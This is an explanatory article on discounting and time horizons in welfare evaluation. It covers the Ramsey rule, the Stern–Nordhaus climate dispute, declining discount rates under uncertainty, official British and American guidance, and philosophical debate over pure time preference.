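# Time Horizons and Discounting in the Evaluation of Welfare

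## Comparing harms that fall at different times

In economics and moral philosophy, discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight because it comes later. A time horizon is the date after which an evaluator stops counting costs and benefits. Governments use both when they decide whether a railway, a vaccine or a cut in greenhouse-gas emissions is worth what it costs. People do something similar, less explicitly, when they save for old age or let a child take a risk. Few people object to discounting money, but applying the same method to how well people's lives go is disputed, because a low enough weight can make almost any later suffering seem unimportant.

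Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Economists often call it "utility" in their formulas. Courses of action can differ in when they help or hurt people as well as in how much. An option's harm profile lists all its harms and benefits with their dates. If an effect is uncertain, the evaluator lists its expected size, which is its size multiplied by its probability. To rank options by their profiles, the evaluator also needs a way to add up harms and benefits that occur at different times.

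### The discounted sum

The usual method is to multiply each entry by a weight that depends on its date, called the discount factor, and add up the results. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) defines the discount factor for a later date as the most society could give up today, in return for one extra unit at that date, before the trade stopped being worth making. If that amount is 0.74 units for a date ten years away, the discount factor for year ten is 0.74.

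The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which this factor falls. When the rate is constant, the factor for year t is 1/(1 + r)^t, and the value of the whole profile is

V = x₀ + x₁/(1 + r) + x₂/(1 + r)² + … + x_T/(1 + r)^T

Here x₁ is the net benefit in year 1, x₂ the net benefit in year 2, and so on up to year T, the time horizon. Harms enter as negative numbers. The formula is compound interest in reverse. A pound that earns 3% a year grows to about £19 in a century, so at a 3% discount rate a pound due in a century is worth about a nineteenth of a pound now.

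| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 7% | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The choice among these rates changes the weight of a harm by less than a factor of two over ten years, but by a factor of more than three hundred over a hundred years. In a well-known dispute over climate policy, the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much spending on emission cuts was worthwhile. Greaves traces the disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. A harm a hundred years away has a weight of about 0.25 at Stern's rate and less than 0.01 at Nordhaus's, a difference of about 33 times. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study commissioned by the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) call long appraisals "hypersensitive"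 to the rate and add that nobody can estimate the right rate without error.

The formula became standard with less supporting argument than one might expect. Paul Samuelson proposed it in a five-page article in 1937, as a model of how one person weighs her present against her future. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), he called it arbitrary as a description of behaviour and disavowed any connection with welfare. Economists began using it almost at once both to describe behaviour and to evaluate welfare. Frederick and colleagues attribute its later dominance to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula.

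They also point to an assumption that few people had discussed. In a discounted sum only the total matters, so a steady life and one that lurches between misery and delight rank as equals if their totals match. Someone who thinks that the shape of a life matters in its own right has nowhere to enter that. Greaves accepts that adding up welfare moment by moment is controversial even for a single life, and gives a practical defence: evaluators usually lack the information that a subtler method would need. That seems fair for a national budget. It is weaker for a choice about one person, where somebody may know quite well how the early years and the late ones hang together. (The sum can handle one kind of connection without trouble. If an injury at twenty makes life worse at fifty, the evaluator enters the second harm at its own date.)

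### Discounting money and discounting welfare

A discount rate that is sensible for money can be a bad one for welfare. A person may prefer a hundred pounds now to a hundred pounds in thirty years because she expects to be richer by then and get less out of the money, or because she may not live to spend it. Neither reason implies that she cares less about her later self. Frederick and colleagues distinguish "time discounting", which covers any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, from "time preference", which is only the preference for immediate utility over delayed utility.

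Pure time preference, written δ, is the yearly rate at which someone discounts welfare only because it comes later. Temporal neutrality is the view that δ should be zero. Someone who holds this view can still consistently discount money at 3%, provided that her reasons concern what the money will do for people.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, but a rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life. The rates differ because extra income benefits people less as they grow richer, whereas the Treasury assumes that an extra year of life does not. At these rates, a benefit in year 30 has a weight of 0.36 if it is in money and 0.64 if it is in health. Pure time preference accounts for only half a percentage point of either rate. Neither rate includes inflation, because officials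 must remove it from the figures before they discount.

Freeman and Groom would abolish the separate health rate. Officials would instead convert health effects into money for each year, with the money value of health rising by perhaps 2% annually, and then apply the general rate. At the standard rate of 3.5%, the result is almost the same as with a separate health rate, because a value that grows at 2% and is discounted at 3.5% shrinks by about 1.5% a year. Either method works, but mixing them is a mistake. An analyst who prices a year of healthy life once, at today's value, and then discounts that fixed price at the rate for money has discounted health itself at 3.5%, probably without meaning to and without having argued for it.

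### A cut-off and a fading weight

A time horizon also assigns weights, but more crudely, giving full weight to harms up to the chosen date and none to later ones. A constant discount rate reduces the weight by the same fraction for each year of delay, so the weight never quite reaches zero.

Discounting and a cut-off differ most clearly in how they treat very large harms. At a 7% discount rate, a harm a hundred years away has to be nearly 870 times as large as a present one to count equally. A big enough disaster could meet that requirement, but a disaster beyond a cut-off counts for nothing, however large it is. A cut-off also counts a harm in full if it falls in the last year inside the horizon and ignores the same harm a year later. An advantage of a cut-off is that its effect is easy to see. Anyone who reads that an analysis stops at year 5 knows what is missing, while a reader who sees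 "7%" has to calculate how much less later harms count.

Many evaluators use both a discount rate and a cut-off. HM Treasury lowers its standard rate to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75, and since 2018 it has ended its calculations at year 125. By then the weight given to an effect has fallen to about 0.027. If the 2.5% rate continued forever, a benefit of one unit in every year after 125 would add only about 1.1 units to the total. The British cut-off therefore removes little from the total when effects stay roughly level, but it matters for harms that grow over time and for enormous harms that begin late.

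### A restriction that helps first and harms later

Suppose a government is considering a restriction that would keep people away from some danger. The restriction would prevent 10 welfare units of harm in year 1 but cause 1 unit of harm a year from year 10 to year 40, perhaps because people who never faced the danger did not learn to manage it.

An evaluator who stops at year 5 sees 10 units of harm prevented and none caused, and approves the restriction. One who counts all 40 years at a zero discount rate sees 10 units prevented and 31 caused, and rejects it. A positive discount rate gives harms less weight the later they occur. At 3%, the 10 units prevented in year 1 count as 10/1.03, or about 9.7. The 31 units caused, one a year from year 10 to year 40, have weights that fall from 0.74 to 0.31 and total about 15.3, so the restriction still fails. At 7%, the totals are about 9.3 units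 prevented and 6.8 caused, so it passes.

| Rate applied to the units | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Verdict over 40 years | First year in which the running total turns against the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 31.0 | reject | 20 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 24.3 | reject | 21 |
| 3% | 9.7 | 15.3 | reject | 26 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10.1 | reject | 37 |
| 7% | 9.3 | 6.8 | accept | never |

Over the full forty years, an evaluator rejects the restriction at discount rates below about 5.3% and accepts it at higher rates. At a zero rate, the verdict depends on the horizon, because the cumulative harm caused equals the harm prevented in year 19 and exceeds it afterward. The effect of the horizon also depends on the rate. At 3%, an evaluator with a 25-year horizon accepts the restriction and one with a 26-year horizon rejects it. At 7%, the horizon makes no difference, even if the later harm never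 ends, because a loss of 1 unit a year from year 10 onward comes to only about 7.8 discounted units, less than the 9.3 gained in year 1.

If one option does at least as well as the other in every year, no horizon or discount rate can reverse the ranking. The ranking can change only if the profiles cross, meaning that each option is better in some years, and even then it may not. If the restriction had caused only 5 units of later harm in total, the profiles would still have crossed, but the restriction would have come out ahead at every horizon and every non-negative discount rate. The test is an undiscounted running total, year by year, of how far one option is ahead. If that total never changes sign, people who disagree about horizons and discount rates can still agree about what to do. In the example, the total is +10 from year 1 through year 9, begins to fall in year 10, passes zero in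 year 19 and ends at −21.

High discount rates favour whatever brings benefits soonest, as Greaves notes of public projects in general, rather than protection as such. In the reverse of the earlier example, a programme costs 10 units in year 1 and yields 1 unit a year from year 10 to year 40. Its benefits exceed its costs at a discount rate of 3% but not at 7%. Flood defences and emission cuts roughly follow this pattern.

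### When the rate settles the matter

American regulators have long used two discount rates, 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data. In 2023, the White House budget office replaced both with a single 2% rate in a revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. It withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

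If an analyst prices each unit of harm in the example at a fixed sum of money and follows the 2023 version of the guidance, the restriction fails, with about 19.2 units caused and 9.8 prevented. Under the 2003 version, it fails at one of the two rates and passes at the other. The results differ even though nothing about the people affected has changed. The analyst has not yet considered whether those who bear the later harm are the same people the restriction protected, whether they agreed to it, or whether someone's suffering at fifty matters less than someone's suffering today.

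The discount rates high enough to justify the restriction are also meant for money, not welfare. For pure time preference, HM Treasury cites a plausible range of 0 to 1% a year, and even at 1% the discounted later harm is more than twice the harm prevented. Anyone who defends the restriction because later welfare counts for less would need a δ several times higher than 1%, or a separate reason to think that much of the later harm will never happen.

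Officials have tried to make the discount rate's effect on such decisions visible. For any project with a horizon over fifty years, HM Treasury requires a second calculation that leaves out pure time preference. It treats the difference between the two results as an estimate of how much pure time preference alone transfers from later people to present ones. Freeman and Groom would drop that test. They want a single rate for each combination of date and risk, and they want officials to publish the undiscounted benefits year by year for projects that span generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

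Their proposal is the more useful of the two for a case like the restriction. Lowering the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% does not change the verdict, because both rates are below 5.3%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the choice of rate hardly matters. The year-by-year figures would show her a large early gain followed by many years of small losses. Seeing the two break-even points, year 19 and 5.3%, would also help, because she could then ask whether there is any good reason to stop counting before year 19 or to use a rate above 5.3%.

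## What goes into a discount rate

The restriction in the example passes only at discount rates above about 5.3%. Whether such a rate is justified depends on its components. Most of an ordinary discount rate consists of economic forecasts and risk estimates. Only one part, pure time preference, is a view about how much future welfare matters. Economists separate the parts with a formula that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, published in 1928.

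### The Ramsey rule in steps

Take one average person at each date and suppose that her welfare then depends only on what she consumes. Consumption here means everything she gets use from, not only what she buys. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, write the total to be maximised as

W = sum over all years t of e^(−δt) × U(C_t)

U(C_t) is the welfare she gets from consuming C_t in year t. The factor e^(−δt) is the continuously compounded version of 1/(1 + δ)^t, and the two are nearly equal when δ is small.

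The aim is to find how much consumption today is worth the same as one extra unit in year t. One extra unit in year t adds e^(−δt) × U′(C_t) to the total, where U′ is marginal utility, the extra welfare from a little more consumption. One extra unit today adds U′(C_0). The discount factor is the first amount divided by the second:

e^(−δt) × U′(C_t) / U′(C_0)

The discount rate also depends on how fast we assume extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The usual assumption is U′(C) = C^(−η). If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much, and if η is 0, it does the same good for rich and poor.

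Finally, let consumption grow at a steady yearly rate g, so that C_t = C_0 × e^(gt). Marginal utility then shrinks by the factor e^(−ηgt), and the discount factor becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t). That is the factor for a constant discount rate of

r = δ + ηg

If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%. Consumption doubles in about 35 years, so an extra pound at that point does half as much good and gets half the weight, even though no one's welfare has been discounted.

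Saving links interest rates to the discount rate. If a pound invested for a year returns more than δ + ηg, people can raise total discounted welfare by consuming less now and more later. Saving more makes consumption grow faster, which raises ηg until further saving no longer helps. In an economy that saved ideally, the return on safe investments would therefore equal δ + ηg. Real economies need not satisfy this, and Freeman and Groom warn officials not to treat the rule as an accounting identity. An evaluator has to choose whether to take the rate from financial markets, which economists call the descriptive approach, or build it from δ, η and g, which they call the prescriptive approach.

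### Later people may be richer

The term ηg is the wealth effect, and it can be large. At 2% growth, people in a century will consume about seven times as much as people do now, so if η is 2, an extra pound would do them about a fiftieth as much good as it would do people today.

The same η also describes how much an evaluator minds inequality between people alive today. Freeman and Groom recommend a value of 1.25 for both purposes. At that value, a pound counts 2.4 times as much when it goes to someone with half the income. Awkwardly, an evaluator who cares more about the poor will spend less on later generations if they will be richer, and more if they will be poorer. If δ is 0.1%, η is 2 and consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the discount rate is −1.9%, so a later loss counts for more than the same loss today.

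The growth forecast also has to be for the people who bear the loss. Average consumption may grow while farmers ruined by a drought get no richer, and a g based on the average is wrong for them. Some people doubt that a wrong matters less when its victim is better off. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers for their values of these terms in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. One recommended an η of 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else.

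Nobody knows what growth will be, and this lowers the rate. Drupp and colleagues give a version of the rule for growth that varies randomly from year to year:

r = δ + ηḡ − ½η(η + 1)σ²

Here ḡ is expected growth and σ² is its variance. The deduction reflects the same caution that makes people save more when their income is insecure. It is small for ordinary fluctuations in growth. With η at 2 and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, it is about 0.3 percentage points.

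The risk of disaster affects the discount rate much more. Suppose δ is zero, η is 2 and consumption normally grows by 2% a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that it drops by 30% and then grows from the lower level. Without that risk, the rate would be 4%. With it, the rate is about 2.9%, according to a formula that Drupp and colleagues take from the economist Christian Gollier. Average growth falls by only a third of a percentage point, but the rate falls by more because an extra pound after a disaster does about twice as much good as a pound today. Freeman and Groom deduct half a percentage point from the British rate for this reason.

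### The benefit may never arrive

A hazard rate is the chance per year that the person, or humanity, will not be there to receive a later benefit. If the rate is constant at h, the chance of still being there in year t is e^(−ht). Multiplying a benefit by this probability is the same as discounting it at the rate h. Someone who thinks the date of a benefit is irrelevant can therefore still discount welfare at a positive rate, because later benefits are less likely to be received and so have a lower expected value.

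HM Treasury has long included a term for "catastrophic risk" in its discount rate. Freeman and Groom break the 3.5% rate down into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for the wealth effect and 1% for this risk, which covers extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If the whole 1% were the annual risk of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving another century. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1% but use it to adjust for the fact that most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least. For projects that mainly bring benefits in a crisis, such as pandemic preparation, they would subtract half a percentage point instead of adding 1%.

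A hazard rate is easy to misuse. An evaluator who has already multiplied each entry in the harm profile by its probability counts the same risk twice if she includes it in the rate. She also needs the right hazard for each effect. The chance that a machine becomes obsolete, for example, cannot be used to estimate whether a child will be alive. And if a policy changes the chance of extinction, she has to count that change as a consequence of the policy, because a fixed rate does not capture it.

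The restriction's harms are measured in units of welfare, so the wealth effect does not apply to them, and their discount rate consists only of pure time preference (δ) and the hazard rate. If δ is zero, the hazard rate would have to be about 5% a year for the restriction to pass. That is roughly the death rate of people around eighty in rich countries. For a child or a young adult, the hazard rate is a small fraction of 1%, so they will almost certainly be alive to suffer the later harm.

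### Money can be invested

At a real return of 3%, a fund of 5.20 grows to 100 in a century. Spending 20 today to prevent a loss of 100 then seems wasteful, because setting aside 5.20 could pay for the loss and leave 14.80 over. This is the reasoning behind market-based discount rates, and it does not assume that later people count for less.

It does depend on the fund. Someone has to set it up, nobody may raid it for a hundred years, and the money has to reach the people who lose. It must also be able to make up for what they lost, which is plausible for a damaged harbour and much less so for a death or an extinct species. If the government would never create the fund, then refusing to spend the 20 simply leaves later people with the loss. (The return on investment is also not something to add to δ + ηg. Under the Ramsey rule, the two are different ways of arriving at the same rate.)

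### Stern and Nordhaus

These components help explain the climate dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Stern's 2007 review for the British government set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and long-run growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. His 0.1% is a hazard rate, the yearly chance of human extinction, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. Pure time preference in the strict sense is zero in his calculation.

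In the climate model he used at the time, Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% and η at 2. He chose both values to make the model reproduce the returns that investors actually get, and did not offer the 1.5% as a moral judgement. Growth varies over the model's time span, so summaries of his overall discount rate differ. Drupp and colleagues give 4.5%, which implies average growth of 1.5%, and Greaves reports 5%, which implies 1.75%. The table uses 4.5% and adds two mixed cases.

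| | δ | η | g | Rate | Worth paying now to avoid a loss of 100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 24.9 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 6.3 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 4.7 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 1.2 |

Stern would pay about twenty times as much as Nordhaus. Nesje and colleagues note that the debate concentrated on δ, but δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 3.1 percentage points between the two rates. Nordhaus's η, which is twice Stern's, contributes another 1.3, and the difference in growth contributes the remaining 0.4. A reader who is persuaded that later welfare counts equally, but keeps Nordhaus's other figures, would pay 4.7 rather than Stern's 24.9.

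Nordhaus lowered δ to 0.1%, raised η to 3 so that the model still matched market returns, and got nearly the same climate policy as before. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks δ alone determines the policy. It is a weaker defence of a 4.5% discount rate, because market returns come from the choices of people saving mostly for themselves and their children, and those choices are poor evidence of what a society owes to people a century from now.

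### When nobody knows the right rate

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in 1998 that people who are unsure of the right rate should use a lower one for more distant dates. He averaged the weights implied by the possible rates, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% and will never change. The figures below use continuous compounding.

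| Year | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Constant rate giving that weight | Rate at which the average is falling that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

By year 100 the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average, so from then on the average falls by about 1% a year. A loss of 100 a century from now has a present value of 18.7, compared with 5.0 if the evaluator had averaged the rates and used 3%. Official schedules with rates that step down over time, like the British one, list the kind of rate shown in the last column.

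Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the same uncertainty seems to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the evaluator wants a fund to be worth 100, on average, in a century. One unit grows to 2.7 at 1% and to 148.4 at 5%, an average of 75.6. She would need to invest only 1.3 today, as if the rate were 4.3%, and this implied rate rises toward 5% as the horizon lengthens.

In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman resolved most of this conflict by considering how rich the recipients of the money would be. Suppose δ is zero, η is 1, and the return on investment equals the growth of consumption, which is either 1% or 5%. About 98% of the fund's average payout then comes in the world where everyone is 148 times as rich as today and hardly needs it, whereas the loss occurs in both worlds. When the evaluator weights each outcome by how much good a pound does there, avoiding a certain loss of 100 is again worth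 18.7. Weitzman's answer still holds, but it follows from the wealth effect under uncertainty, and his averaging of weights is not valid for every kind of uncertainty.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rate is permanent. If the rate were instead drawn anew each year, with even odds of 1% or 5%, good and bad years would largely cancel out. The discount rate would stay at about 2.98% at every horizon, and the loss of 100 would be worth about 5.1. How far the discount rate should decline is therefore partly an empirical question. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that the swings in growth were too small and short-lived to produce much of a decline. They find a larger decline only when they allow that growth may settle into a lasting new pattern that nobody can identify today. The rate then falls by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred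 years and little after that, which is less than the official schedule had assumed.

A declining schedule can also lead a government to abandon its own plans. Under the schedule that Freeman and Groom propose, officials today would discount the step from year 40 to year 41 at 2.5%. Forty years later, their successors would discount the same step at 3%, and might cancel a project for that reason alone. Weitzman's reasoning does not require governments to change plans for this reason. In his example, people eventually find out whether the rate is 1% or 5%, and a change of plan would reflect what they had learned. New information would not justify a change of plan that happened only because the schedule returns to its highest rate every year.

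A further difficulty arises when the uncertainty is really disagreement about values. In 2001 Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for the right rate for climate policy and, according to Drupp and colleagues, got answers from −3% to 27%. At year 300 a rate of −3% gives a weight of about 8,100. If someone averaged the weights that these answers imply, a single respondent out of 2,000 who chose that rate would be enough to make a loss at that date count about four times as much as a loss today, whatever the others said. Averaging makes sense for someone who does not know which forecast of growth is right, but it is much less clear why a person with a settled view on δ should accept a weight determined mainly by the lowest rate that anyone else chose.

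### What experts recommend

Weitzman asked economists only for a final rate, so his survey could not show why they disagreed. Drupp and colleagues identified 627 economists who had published on discounting and asked them about the components of the rate as well; 197 replied. The survey asked for world averages, over more than a hundred years, of growth, pure time preference, η and the risk-free interest rate. It also asked what overall rate each economist would recommend, the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable with, and how much weight a government should give to justice toward future generations relative to market returns.

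The median recommended rate was 2% and the mean 2.3%, down from 3% and 4% in Weitzman's survey. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters of respondents found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. For δ, the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. The authors conclude that they cannot confirm a claim by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, that experts broadly agree on a δ at or near zero.

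Only 21% of the economists recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule, δ + ηg, gives with their own values. On average, the economists recommended a rate about one percentage point lower than the rule gives. In their comments, they mentioned uncertainty about growth and the rising value of things that markets do not supply, such as wild nature. A government that puts expert values of δ, η and g into the simple formula will therefore tend to get a higher rate than the experts would choose.

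Nesje and colleagues later sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on discounting, and 29 answered.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended rate, median | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Recommended rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| δ, median | 0.5% | 0% |
| δ, mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Share giving δ as zero | 25% | 64% |
| η, mean | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Weight on justice rather than market returns, mean | 61.5% | 78.5% |

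All but one of the philosophers who gave a range would accept 2%. But only 15 philosophers gave any numbers, and as few as 10 answered some questions. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference. The philosophers who declined to give numbers may also be those who reject the framework most strongly, since many of the written comments are arguments for replacing the utilitarian sum altogether.

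In both groups, the most frequent reason for a δ above zero was that society might not survive to benefit. That risk is a hazard rate in the terms used here, so the average values of δ overstate how many of these experts think that later welfare matters less in itself. A survey cannot settle the moral question of whether later welfare could matter less, though it can correct false reports of a consensus.

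### The rates governments use

Britain's standard rate was 3.5% from 2003 until the autumn of 2026. The University of York (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a cut to 3% in the Budget and promised to review the rate every five years. Ministers fully accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in Freeman and Groom's review and partly accepted another five. At the new rate, a benefit in year 30 has a weight of 0.41, up from 0.36.

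The review's own 3% comes from new values for the terms. Freeman and Groom leave δ at 0.5%, raise η to 1.25 and lower growth to 1.5%, because the old figure of 2% described the second half of the twentieth century. Subtracting the half point for disasters gives 1.875%. They round this to 2% after comparing it with the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, foreign guidance and survey answers, and then add the 1% for risk. They would lower the total to 2.5% after year 30 and 2.25% after year 75. Their 2% matches the median in the economists' survey, but the two are not fully independent, because Freeman and Groom also co-wrote both expert surveys.

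The United States has moved the other way, replacing a 2% rate for regulations, which fell gradually to 1.1% for very distant effects, with the older rates of 3% and 7%. For the federal government's own programmes, which Circular A-94 covers, the Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked the 2023 text and restored the 1992 version, whose base rate is 7%. The office also publishes lower rates each year for comparing, say, leasing a building with buying it, but according to its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), these do not apply to regulations or to the costs and benefits of public investment.

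The choice of discount rate has large effects on climate policy. Nesje and colleagues cite a calculation by the first Trump administration in which raising the rate from 3% to 7% cut the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide to one seventh. When New York State lowered its rate from 3% to 2%, its estimate rose from $40 to $125.

### Whether health is discounted like money

Under American guidance, agencies discount health effects at the same rates as money. The 2003 circular gives an argument for this that does not depend on impatience. If an agency discounts costs but not health, a programme that saves a hundred lives for a fixed sum looks better if it starts next year, because the lives still count in full and the discounted cost is lower. The same will be true next year, so the agency never starts. This argument is strong against a zero rate for health but weaker against a rate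 that is merely lower than the one for money, because the health benefits lost by waiting eventually outweigh the savings.

British public bodies have discounted health benefits at different rates. *FCERM grant in aid discount rates, price indices and capping*, official guidance on flood defences that predates the 2026 cut, shows how much the Treasury's separate health rate matters. One unit of ordinary benefit every year for a century came to 29.8 discounted units, while the same stream of benefits to life or mental health came to 54.4. NICE, which decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, has nevertheless used 3.5% for health, according to a question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*.

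NICE allows a 1.5% discount rate in exceptional cases, for treatments that restore very ill people to nearly full health for a long time. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* covers appraisals from 2007 to March 2026 and finds 14 in which the lower rate was considered and four that met the conditions, mostly for very rare diseases or for children. If a treatment cures a child at age five, a healthy year at 65 has a weight of 0.41 at the lower rate and 0.13 at the standard rate.

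Under Freeman and Groom's method, whether the cut in the Treasury's headline rate should also lower the rate for health depends on how fast the money value of health grows. If officials discount at 3% and that value grows by 2% a year, a healthy year three decades away has a weight of 0.75. If it grows by 1.5%, in line with the new forecast for consumption, the weight is 0.64, the same as under the old health rate. Freeman and Groom accept about 2% as a default for now and want officials to measure how much more people will pay for health as their incomes rise.

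## May a person rationally care less about her own later welfare?

The surveys of economists and philosophers covered δ for society as a whole. Pure time preference is simpler to test within a single life, because no one else's claims are involved. Suppose the restriction protects one child, and the same child bears the harm from year 10 to year 40 as an adult. She is spared 10 units early and suffers 31 later. Suppose also that she is certain to live through those years, and that a unit of welfare will matter as much to her then as it does now. May she still give the later units less weight because they are later?

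### The case for temporal neutrality

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, answered no in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), holding that "hereafter" as such deserves neither more nor less regard than "now". Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, finds the same view in Adam Smith, whose prudent person looks at her life as an impartial spectator would, and in John Rawls, who denied that being earlier or later is in itself a rational reason for more or less regard. Sidgwick, Smith and Rawls all allowed a person to discount for uncertainty. The philosopher David Brink also lets her care about the shape of her life, for instance by preferring to go from rags to riches rather than from riches to rags. This is compatible with temporal neutrality because she can endorse the same order from every point in her life.

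The argument has four premises:

1. A unit of welfare is as good for her when it comes, whatever the date.
2. Later welfare is as fully hers as present welfare.
3. If she cares less about one of two equal gains, some difference between them must justify it.
4. A difference in date alone justifies nothing.

It follows that she should not care less about welfare only because it comes later. The premise that a unit of welfare is equally good at any date is true by definition, since equal units of welfare are units that are equally good whenever they occur. The other three premises are open to dispute.

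Derek Parfit defended the demand for a justifying difference with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his pains as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pains on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, he knows the agony will hurt just as much, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as anyone would. Most readers think his preference is irrational even though he has all the facts right. If so, a preference can be irrational just because it rests on an arbitrary distinction, and caring less about a pain because it is a year away looks like a milder case of this.

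Not everyone accepts the verdict on Parfit's man. The philosopher Sharon Street has defended such people as coherent eccentrics. Economists mostly follow David Hume in holding that no single preference is contrary to reason, and that preferences can be criticised only for not fitting together. The man also changes his mind predictably. On Monday he happily exchanges a mild pain on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday, but on Tuesday he would give almost anything to undo the exchange. This change of mind may explain some of his apparent irrationality, and a person who discounts at a steady rate does not have that fault.

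The demand for a reason may also be too strict. If someone can use an opera ticket this month or next, has no reason to favour either, and feels like going this month, it would be odd to call her irrational. Callender uses this case in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* to present an argument by the philosophers Lowry and Peterson. They accept that time gives no reason for a preference, but think it may still be a neutral ground on which she can rationally act. Callender agrees.

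The opera case is a tie, however, and a positive δ does more than break ties. At 3% a year, it leads a person to choose 10 units now over 24 units in thirty years. The extra 14 units are a reason to wait, and it is hard to see how something that gives no reason could outweigh them. If dates may only break ties, δ in the discounted sum is still zero. To get a positive δ, Lowry and Peterson would also have to claim that a person may let a neutral consideration count against her own welfare, which is close to what Sidgwick denied.

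Callender's own objection is to the idea that two outcomes could differ in date alone. As time passes, people age, their tastes change and death gets closer, and our laws of nature may make this unavoidable. If we strip all of this away to find a "pure" time preference, we are left with a creature so unlike us that we can learn little about our own choices from its choices. He draws a comparison with distance in space. People pay to live far from a rubbish dump because they dislike the smell, and nobody looks for an additional, pure preference about miles. Preston Greene replies that a preference is objectionable if it rests even partly on the date, so we need not isolate the pure part. Callender doubts that we can separate the parts so neatly.

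He gives a good reason to distrust any experiment that claims to have measured δ, but little support for using a positive δ in a calculation. Ageing is already counted through smaller benefits, and the risk of death through the hazard rate, so neither is a reason to add δ.

### Caring less about past pains

People also treat past pain differently from future pain, which is easy to confuse with nearness bias, the preference for having good things soon and bad things later. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either she had a long, painful operation yesterday, or she will have a much shorter one tomorrow. Many people in her place would rather learn that the operation is over, even though that means more pain over their whole lives.

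A person can be relieved that a pain is behind her and still give every future year the same weight, so this preference does not require nearness bias. If her relief is rational, it refutes Spinoza's view that reason treats past, present and future alike, and defenders of neutrality can no longer argue that one's position in time could never matter. But it does not show that next year matters less than next week.

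The usual discounting formulas do not fit people's attitudes to past pain. A 3% discount rate extended backwards gives a pain thirty years ago 2.4 times the weight of a pain today, and older pains even more, which is roughly the opposite of how people feel. Economists usually leave the past out because no decision can change it. Callender points out that attitudes to the past can still affect decisions, since a customer may pay less for a service she has already had than for one still to come.

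### Why a constant rate seemed the only rational one

Economists who would not criticise any single preference could still ask whether a person's preferences are consistent over time. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked when someone who keeps reconsidering her plan will still approve of her original one. His answer, that she must discount at a constant rate, made "exponential discounting" the accepted standard of rationality.

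Let D(d) be the weight a person gives to welfare d days away. She compares A units on one day with B units a week later by comparing A × D(d) with B × D(d + 7). As the two dates approach, d gets smaller, and her choice is guaranteed to stay the same, whatever the amounts, only if D(d + 7)/D(d) is the same for every d. This must hold for gaps of any length, so the weight has to fall by the same fraction every day. Rates of zero and 50% a day both meet this condition.

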